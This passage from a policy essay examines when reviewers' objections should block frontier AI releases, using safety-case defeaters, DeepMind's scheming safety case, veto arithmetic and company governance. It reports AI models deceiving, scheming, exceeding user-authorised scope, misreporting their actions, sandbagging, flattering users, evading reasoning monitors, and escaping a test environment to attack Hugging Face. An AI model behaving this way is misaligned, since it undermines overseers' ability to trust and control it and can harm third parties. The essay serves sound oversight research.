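Severity is the most familiar test, since state laws and federal bills already use thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries. It keeps disputes over minor harms from delaying a launch, but it doesn't measure how likely the reviewer is to be right. The objection in the biological-weapons example would meet the test because of its subject, even if the reviewer had spent the month finding nothing.

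An evidence test would require the reviewer to show something, such as a working attack. The reviewer in the example had one, but the developer patched it. The objection now rests on an inference about the next attack, which a strict evidence test would exclude even if it were sound. The test would also benefit developers who limit access, because a reviewer with less access will usually have less to show.

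Officials could instead ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the objection were correct. If the reviewer had doubted only the staff who close suspicious accounts, and the other two safeguards were enough alone, the release could go ahead. The actual objection is that the safeguards together may not stop a patient attacker. The whole safety case depends on their stopping such an attacker, so this objection could block the release.

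The reviewer's standing is the easiest thing to check. A rule could give blocking force only to government institutes or accredited evaluators, which would keep out competitors and cranks. But it wouldn't separate an accredited reviewer's good objections from its bad ones, and it would exclude outsiders, who sometimes find serious flaws. Standing doesn't settle arguments over severity either. FAR.AI, a nonprofit led by Gleave, tests unreleased models for many developers. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to the group but dispute how serious its findings are and don't guarantee to act on them.

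The last test would require the reviewer to name a remedy, which would protect the developer from an objection that nothing could satisfy. In the example, the reviewer might agree to withdraw the objection if a new team of testers attacked the patched model for a month and failed. But the most serious objection may be about a problem nobody knows how to fix, and it would be odd to release a model for that reason. A better version would require the reviewer to say what evidence would change their mind, even if nobody can produce it yet.

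### Defeaters and residual doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems, arranges a safety case as a tree that shows which claims the conclusion depends on. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those. Each objection, called a defeater, targets a particular point in the tree.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. Each defeater is investigated with its own argument and evidence. If the defeater is refuted, the doubt is dismissed, but if it is sustained, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until the doubt is resolved in one of these ways, the affected claim and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. Followed strictly, the method would block a release by default over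 any relevant doubt, however small.

An objection that can't be refuted can still be settled as a residual doubt, which means that someone assesses the risk it poses and formally accepts that risk. The objection in the biological-weapons example would probably have to be settled this way, because nobody can test every possible attack to refute it. The developer would estimate how likely a successful attack was and how much harm it would do, then explain why the risk was tolerable. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for making that estimate, which is especially hard for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

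Whether an objection delays a release then depends largely on who may accept the doubt. If the developer may accept it, it can release the model after some extra paperwork, but if only a regulator may, the developer has to wait for the regulator's decision.

A numerical threshold might seem to avoid this problem. An objection could block a release whenever it lowered confidence in the main claim below, say, 95%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the arithmetic on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, the overall confidence is their product, so 95% overall requires about 99.3% in each:

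0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

An objection that lowered one component to 90% would bring the total down to about 86%. With the paper's less optimistic illustrative figures, the total was only 17% before anyone raised a defeater. A 95% threshold would therefore hold almost any release, whether or not a reviewer objected. It would also penalise thorough developers, since every extra claim adds some doubt. Real claims often overlap or support each other, which simple multiplication doesn't account for, but nobody has shown how to get reliable figures for a whole frontier safety case.

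The same paper has a method for ranking defeaters, so that a team with limited time knows where to start. The team first deals with any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument. It then takes those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument if they proved right. It scores the rest with a formula:

score = (probability × its weight + impact × its weight) / (effort × its weight)

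Probability is the chance that the defeater will prove right. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and effort is how hard the defeater would be to resolve. Each is a number between 0 and 1.

The paper's worked example compares two doubts about the seven-day claim. One is that new kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for many weeks. The other is that managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures. With invented figures and equal weights, the detection problem scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the shutdown problem scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The team should investigate detection first because it has the higher score.

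This is a sensible way to schedule work, but the score would be a poor test for a veto. Effort is in the denominator, so an objection ranks lower if it is harder to resolve. If the detection problem needed the maximum effort of 1, its score would fall to 0.83, below the shutdown problem's, although it would be no less dangerous. The formula also leaves out the size of the possible harm. The two steps before the scoring are more useful to a regulator, because they identify the objections that would defeat the argument or force a redesign.

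Some safety engineers would be wary of making even those steps a fixed rule. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards. They value safety cases because developers can fit them to a particular system and revise them throughout its life. That is a good reason not to prescribe what a safety case must contain, but a weaker reason not to publish the kinds of flaw that will stop a release, since developers can't prepare for them without knowing them in advance.

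### What a review of DeepMind's safety case would have blocked

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's attempt to find flaws in the argument, and provides a rare example of a serious set of objections.

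Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then went through the argument piece by piece, weighed the test results, and built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case doesn't justify its conclusion.

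DeepMind's argument has two halves. A scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted itself. Their main objections fare very differently under the tests:

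| Objection | Does the conclusion depend on it? | Evidence for the objection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim is broader than the argument, and "severe harm" has no definition | Yes, as DeepMind worded the claim | Anyone can check the text | Narrow the claim and define the term |
| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | Only if the case for lack of awareness also fails | Past accidents at companies with ordinary oversight | Justify the required level of stealth or lower it |
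| The awareness tests are too narrow | Only if the case for lack of stealth also fails | Nine of the 11 tests check much the same behavior | Add more varied tests and longer ones |
| The model may have deliberately underperformed | Yes, because both abilities were measured by tests | DeepMind acknowledges the possibility, but nobody has shown that it happened | Disclose any countermeasures |
| The case contains no assurance about how the company manages safety | Yes, if product tests are never enough by themselves | Practice in other safety-critical industries | Add evidence about processes, staff and governance |

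The objection about deliberate underperformance is the most damaging to the argument because it casts doubt on every test result, but it also has the least direct evidence. A regulator that considered only what the conclusion depends on would block the release over this objection, while one that required evidence that the underperformance had occurred would allow it. The objection to the wording would also block the release under the first standard, though DeepMind could answer much of it by rewriting a few sentences.

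Two of the objections are strongest together. If exceptional stealth is unnecessary, DeepMind can still argue that the model lacks the required awareness, but that defence is also weak if the awareness tests are too narrow. A regulator that assessed each objection separately might dismiss both, even though together they undermine DeepMind's argument.

The other two tests, severity and standing, don't separate the objections. Every objection concerns severe harm, because that is the subject of the safety case. (DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.) The objections also all come from the same team, which includes Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0. But no regulator had appointed the team, and some members had never worked on a safety case. A rule based on expertise might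 therefore let all the objections block a release, while one based on accreditation would exclude them all.

A rule for stopping releases also has to specify what a reviewer's evidence must show. The reviewers had good evidence that the safety case was incomplete, but they did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm. Several of their objections would have stopped the release if a reviewer only had to find a serious hole in the safety case, but none would have if a reviewer had to prove danger.

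It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used the safety case to decide on deployment, so we can't tell from the review whether a hold would have been right. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they describe the case as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. A regulator that blocked Gemini on these grounds would probably have had to block its competitors too. Blocking Gemini would also have given DeepMind a reason to be less candid next time, since the company had volunteered half the defeaters.

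Six people working full time would need about three weeks to complete one round of comments, not counting time for the developer to reply. But the reviewers found some of the largest gaps very early, and they write that with closer contact they could have quickly sent the case back and asked for the missing information. A regulator could first check for a defined claim, a description of the system and a risk analysis, and start the full review only when it has all three.

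### Two systems that already sort objections

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate. Before it publishes a standard, a steering group of about 15 area directors reviews the document. Any director can enter a position called DISCUSS, which stops the document until the director clears it. A director with a smaller concern can instead attach a comment, which does not stop the document.

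The steering group's published criteria for DISCUSS let a director block a specification that is too unclear for different programmers to build compatible versions, that would create serious security holes, or that would damage the internet if widely used. Directors are not supposed to block a document over style, or because they would have preferred another technically sound approach. They also may not say that something seems wrong and promise to explain later, or paste in an outsider's review that they can't defend themselves. If a director won't withdraw an objection, the group can hold an alternate ballot, in which a two-thirds majority can approve the document anyway.

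These rules combine several of the tests by requiring that the objector have standing, that the flaw be serious, and that the director explain it. The reviewer in the biological-weapons example could probably meet similar criteria, because it can describe the weakness and how it found the first attack. An evaluator that filed a vague objection on the last day to gain time could not meet them.

The comparison is limited because a frontier developer would have much more reason to fight an objection and to press the other reviewers to override it. The directors and the people who write a standard mostly want the same thing, and a late standard rarely costs anyone $20 million a day.

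Britain's nuclear regulators let a project advance with objections still open. In the Generic Design Assessment, which began in 2007, they examine a reactor design before a company builds it at a particular site. In December 2011 the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency gave interim acceptance to two designs, EDF and Areva's UK EPR with 31 unresolved issues and Westinghouse's AP1000 with 51. The companies had to submit a plan for resolving each issue, and nobody could start safety-related construction of the nuclear part of a plant until the regulators had cleared all the issues with its design. The regulators left less urgent points, known as assessment findings, for whoever built the plant.

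EDF and Areva cleared their 31 issues in a year and received final acceptance in December 2012. Westinghouse had no British customer and stopped work after the interim decision. It resumed in 2014 and finished in March 2017, more than five years after the list appeared. Under the same rule, the length of the hold therefore depended on how much of a hurry the company was in.

Interim acceptance was safe because a reactor design alone can't expose anyone to radiation, and the regulators kept control of the later, dangerous step. An AI regulator could similarly accept a model for testing with a few trusted customers, and list what the developer must resolve before general release and, separately, before publishing the weights. But it would have to require the developer to resolve each important issue before the step that could cause the harm. If a reviewer objects because of what any member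 of the public could extract from the model, letting the developer resolve the objection after general release would mean the objection couldn't block that release.

### When several reviewers each have a veto

A frontier model may have several reviewers, and a rule that seems reasonable for one of them can work badly for five. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound models and misses 30% of serious flaws, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one objection is enough, a sound model gets through only when all five stay quiet. The chance of a needless hold is therefore

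1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

In return, a flawed model gets through only if all five reviewers miss the flaw. The chance of that is 0.3^5, or 0.24%.

Requiring two objections changes both numbers:

| Rule | Sound models held | Flawed models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.24% |
| Any two of five | 8% | 3% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 16% |

The two-of-five rule causes fewer needless holds than a single reviewer and lets fewer flawed models through. Compared with giving each of the five reviewers a veto, it avoids four-fifths of the needless holds but lets through about 13 times as many flawed models.

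In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every level must approve a project with those in which any one unit can approve it. Requiring approval at every level stops more bad projects but also more good ones, so the better structure depends partly on how many of the projects are bad.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious flaw. With five separate vetoes, reviewers would hold virtually all 10 flawed models, but also 37 of the 90 sound ones. Nearly four in five holds would be mistakes, and officials might get used to overruling them. Under the two-of-five rule, reviewers would still catch nearly all the flawed models but hold only about seven sound ones.

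The right rule also depends on the costs. In the earlier example, releasing a flawed model cost $5 billion after a recall, and a 30-day hold cost $600 million. At those costs, giving each of the five reviewers a veto is cheaper than the two-of-five rule only if more than about 61% of the models that reach review are flawed. If the harm were a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. This suggests that one reviewer should be able to stop a release over a possible mass-casualty event, while a second reviewer should have to agree for smaller harms.

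More reviewers help only if they look for flaws in different ways. The figures above assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they run the same tests or learned their methods from the same developer. Suppose that in half of all cases the five reviewers reach the same verdict, as if they were one person, and in the other half they judge independently. With five separate vetoes, the share of flawed models released then rises from 0.24% to about 15%, barely better than the roughly 17% under the two-of-five rule. The separate vetoes still hold back 25% of sound models, compared with 9% under the two-of-five rule.

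A counting rule can also fail when reviewers have different expertise. If only one of the five knows enough biology to spot a flaw, the other four will support the objection only by accident. The two-of-five rule would then release the flawed model about 74% of the time, compared with 20% if the biologist's objection alone could block release. The second opinion should therefore come from another biologist.

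Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even when the group as a whole would have judged it a mistake. When several reviewers each have a veto, the risk is excessive caution, because the most pessimistic reviewer determines the outcome. Adding reviewers increases that risk. With ten reviewers at the same error rates, the chance of blocking a sound model is 65%.

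The unilateralist's curse also supports having some veto. If five developers have similar models, the one that worries least will probably release first, and a shared reviewer could correct for its optimism. Developers and reviewers should both compare evidence before any of them acts alone. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case found it useful to make individual assessments first and discuss them afterwards, which kept early opinions from influencing everyone else's.

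### Objections for effect, and doubts that stay private

Reviewers will adapt to whatever test a regulator chooses. If only severe harms count, a reviewer with a modest concern has a reason to call it catastrophic. Under Anthropic's June framework, evaluators would soon learn when to call a risk "significant". A reviewer might also maintain an objection to win concessions that have little to do with the danger, such as a longer contract or access to the developer's next model.

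Making the objector explain and sign the objection discourages some of this. An IETF director who blocks a document has to defend the decision to colleagues, who can see how often that director has blocked other documents. An AI regulator could publish each reviewer's record, including how many objections the reviewer later withdrew and how many serious flaws the reviewer missed. Publishing only the withdrawn objections would discourage reviewers from objecting.

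Reviewers may also raise too few objections, and stronger vetoes may make this more common. A reviewer who knows that an objection will cost a client $600 million may decide that a small doubt isn't worth raising. Evaluators that depend on developers for work and access have even more reason to keep quiet. The IETF's comments and the nuclear regulators' assessment findings help by letting reviewers record a doubt without stopping anything.

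Even a reviewer with no stake in the outcome may not raise a concern. Suppose again that one model in ten is flawed. With the error rates above, a reviewer who finds something worrying should put the chance of a real flaw at 44%. If four equally accurate colleagues have all found nothing, that chance falls to about 1%, and staying quiet seems reasonable.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found the same problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes guilty. A strategic juror may take the others' votes as evidence and vote guilty despite private doubts. If all the jurors do this, the jury can convict more innocent people than under majority rule. Similarly, five reviewers who each rely on the others' silence might all let through a flaw that any one of them would have reported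 if reviewing alone.

A regulator can reduce this risk by separating the reviewers' reports from the decision to hold a release. Each reviewer would record its findings, and its confidence in them, before learning what the others thought. Someone else would then decide whether the findings together justified a hold.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies already grade security flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed a similar system for jailbreaks when it restored access to Fable 5, after a dispute over a jailbreak had led to the model's suspension. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software.

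Anthropic then published an early draft, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on July 3. The draft covers only cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four questions determine the score:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
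- How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

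A version for biology could help assess the developer's remark about textbooks. The two sides would compare what the model revealed with what an attacker could already find, instead of arguing about whether the information was public. The jailbreak would score zero if the model added nothing, but the remark would not rebut the objection if the model organised scattered facts into a usable plan.

The draft is less suited to deciding whether to release a model. Its scale gives a jailbreak no points for ease of discovery if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person keeps it secret, which makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first. But a reviewer who finds a jailbreak before launch will normally keep it secret, and the lower score wouldn't reflect the chance that an attacker finds it later. The scale also grades only jailbreaks that somebody has found, while the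 remaining objection in the biological-weapons example is about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

People can raise a score above the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the developer doesn't expect to have a fix soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. A developer therefore can't argue a score down after the calculation, though it could still dispute the answers to the four questions. The draft doesn't settle who would do the scoring, which matters a great deal if developers and testers already disagree about severity.

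The work has since moved to a wider industry group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all four companies, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of use. The system is still only a proposal, and it comes from the companies whose models it would grade. Anthropic's draft was meant to give developers and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks, and it sets no score at which a release must be delayed.

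## Whether developers act on objections that cannot stop them

A veto changes the outcome only when the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. If developers already wait whenever a reviewer has a good point, a blocking default mostly adds delay. But advisory objections offer little protection if developers heed them only when a delay would do the developers little harm.

The earlier cost figures give a rough idea of how reliably developers would have to act on sound objections. Suppose reviewers raise 100 objections that developers dispute, and 30 of them are sound. A 30-day hold costs $600 million, so holding every model costs $60 billion. Releasing a flawed model costs $5 billion, even with a recall. Under an advisory default, developers will sometimes wait needlessly, say on 14 of the 70 mistaken objections. The advisory default then costs less than a compulsory hold only if developers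 also wait on at least 23 of the 30 sound objections.

### What would show that advice works

In the biological-weapons example, the developer patched the attack the reviewer demonstrated but dismissed the reviewer's doubt about the next one. The developer and the reviewer could then record the same case differently, as a finding the developer acted on or as an objection it ignored.

Much of the public evidence comes from cases in which an outside tester demonstrated a flaw and the developer agreed and fixed it. These cases are good evidence that outside testing is useful, but they provide little evidence about vetoes, because a veto is unnecessary when the tester and developer agree.

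A dispute is informative only if the developer thought the reviewer was wrong and would have lost substantial money by waiting. Someone must also have recorded the objection before the launch, since the two sides may remember it differently afterwards. If developers waited in most such cases, including when a rival had just released something better, a veto would add little. If they fixed the problems that were cheap to fix and released without fixing the expensive ones, the case for a veto would be much stronger.

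### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, an unresolved objection from the company's own safety reviewers is only advice. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the group's members and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

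OpenAI's board can overrule management. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". The delay is not automatic, so the directors on the committee have to act to impose it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve releases. The campaign does value one concession, that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety.

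Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it is sensible to judge his committee the same way.

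Outside reviewers have less standing. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI "may" ask independent experts for their views. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. If the reviewer in the example were advising OpenAI, the reviewer's doubt would be one piece of evidence for the advisory group, whose conclusion doesn't bind the chief executive.

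It has also become harder to tell who would raise an internal objection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists handle separate risks, so Jain may have to put together any objection that spans several of them.

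The most detailed comparison of Anthropic and Google DeepMind covers their December 2025 policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases. They could seek internal and external feedback, and they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. DeepMind's framework came closer to a blocking default on paper, because a model with dangerous capabilities could reach general release only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. But DeepMind didn't identify the body, so outsiders couldn't tell how independent it was of the people who wanted to launch.

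*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether anyone has the job of challenging management. OpenAI, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 scored highest on this, at 50%. Anthropic and Meta scored 25%, and the other seven companies scored 10% or below.

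| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or below |
| An executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or below |
| An oversight body besides the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| A promise not to suppress outside findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All risk governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% |

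OpenAI earned its marks for challenging management through its advisory group, though Stelling and colleagues noted that leaders can decide without the group. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a vague policy would score badly even if its safety staff were stubborn. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the same 12 companies' policies. Few of the 12, however, had given anyone the job of arguing for a halt.

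### When developers changed course

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions.

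Supporters of an advisory default can fairly cite this case. No law or regulator made OpenAI wait, and the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away. But the evidence came from its own tests, and its head of safety systems agreed with it. OpenAI might have responded very differently to an outside reviewer whose doubts it rejected.

The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. Customers could therefore keep using a leading product that was less than four weeks old. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

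In 2025, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic kept training the model, released a later version that it believed had largely fixed the problem, and published Apollo's advice in the launch documentation. An advisory system can do little better than this, but the developer still judged whether its own fix was enough, which is what the two sides dispute in the biological-weapons example.

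Government testers have prompted changes too. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards. This went further than the developer in the example did, because restructuring deals with a whole class of attacks. In both cases, however, the testers could demonstrate the problem, and neither company disputed it.

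Counts that include the advice a company turned down are rarer, but one exists for an earlier OpenAI release. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review how it had tested whether someone could retrain the models to be dangerous. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. It ran new tests and corrected its paper, but published the weights with the other three urgent recommendations still open. Acting on 75% of the urgent advice is respectable, but the recommendations were about improving the assessment, and most were far less disruptive than delaying the launch.

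It is harder to say why OpenAI widened its internal monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways an AI agent could avoid the monitoring OpenAI had in July. It also reported that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI had already announced broader coverage by the time the review appeared. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required monitoring for all such runs and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model.

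OpenAI said it made the change because its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It did not cite an outside review as a reason. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. METR's work may have influenced the details, but the attack probably did more to persuade OpenAI than advice could have. That pattern is discouraging for dangers where the first incident might be a catastrophe.

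The new monitoring system has its own blocking default. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't be sure. OpenAI opposes letting CAISI's doubts hold up a launch, but in this narrower setting it has put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Pausing one internal task is much less disruptive than delaying a product, which may explain the difference.

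### When they released anyway

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

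Like the reviewer in the biological-weapons example, those testers were experts who felt uneasy but had no proof. OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the measurable benefits. The company learned from the mistake, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with its promise. But it could learn because the harm was visible and the update was easy to withdraw.

GPT-6 Astra is a more ambiguous case. Before the release, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra while it continued to investigate. Because Astra was its first model to cross its "critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI gave access only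 to businesses at first, so that they could repair weaknesses in their software.

The phased launch responded to the hacking risk but did much less about the monitoring problem, since a model can evade a monitor as easily in a business as anywhere else. OpenAI may well have been right that the risk was acceptable. Because OpenAI raised the concern itself, it did not have to satisfy an independent reviewer before the launch.

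Outside reviews of companies' risk reports have often come too late to affect a release. In October 2025, five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on whether the model might sabotage the work of people relying on it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. The review could improve the next report, and publishing the disagreement let others assess it. But the review couldn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a launch if METR had reached the opposite conclusion.

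### The objections nobody hears about

A company that delays a model for safety reasons looks responsible, so it has much more reason to publicize a delay than an objection it overruled. The evaluator may be unable to publicize the objection if its contract lets the developer control publication. In December 2025, none of the companies' policies promised to let evaluators publish their findings without suppression, as the zeros in the ratings table show.

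Suppose a developer receives 100 serious objections and acts on half of them. If the public learns of 80% of the objections it acts on but only 10% of those it ignores, the public record will contain 40 objections it acted on and five it ignored, so it will appear to act on 89% of objections. Under the same assumptions, a developer that acted on only 20 of 100 objections would appear to act on two-thirds of them, because the record would contain 16 it acted on and eight it ignored.

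These percentages are invented, and the bias could be smaller. Journalists and former employees also have reasons to reveal overruled objections, which may interest them more than accepted ones. Developers can also keep good decisions private. OpenAI, for example, confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A handful of published cases therefore can't establish how often developers listen to objections, whatever those cases show.

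A better record would list every serious objection a reviewer raised before launch, with the date, the developer's answer and what the developer did. OpenAI's federal blueprint would produce part of this list, since it would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their own responses. After a few years, researchers could check how often developers delayed a launch and whether the objections they overruled turned out to be right.

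Reviewers working inside the companies could also make the public record of disagreements less biased. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within. The arrangement includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. If those protocols let an assessor report that OpenAI overruled it, outsiders will learn about disagreements that would once have stayed private, but if OpenAI can delay or narrow such reports, much of the bias will remain.

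There would be more to check if developers had to write down their reasoning earlier. On the day OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Even a rough document, written before anyone knows how the model will turn out, would make it harder for a developer to claim later that an objection had never mattered to the argument.

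### What a rival's release does to voluntary restraint

Even an unbiased record would cover only the conditions in which developers made those decisions. A company that is willing to delay deployment while it leads may be less willing when it is losing customers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

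Such a clause is reasonable up to a point, since strict safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. In the biological-weapons example, though, the clause would let the developer answer the reviewer without showing that its safeguards could stop the next attack. The developer would only have to show that they were better than a competitor's and that relaxing its own standard added little risk.

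Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one developer releases a model with poor safeguards, and a second lowers its own to slightly above that level. A third can then cite both competitors to justify weak safeguards. Each company may be right that its own release adds little risk, because earlier releases have already raised the baseline. A reviewer who objects to the third release would be objecting to a standard the other two companies already follow.

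In September 2026, OpenAI said it would work for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Until such standards exist, the April 2025 clause leaves the company free to lower its own safeguard requirements when a rival does, which is also when accepting a reviewer's objection would hurt it most.

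## What happens to the model while the dispute is decided

When a developer appeals against a government block, somebody has to decide whether people may use the model in the meantime. If the model stays blocked for six months, few customers may still want it even if the developer wins. Allowing its use during those six months may let attackers get what they need from it before the government wins.

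### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

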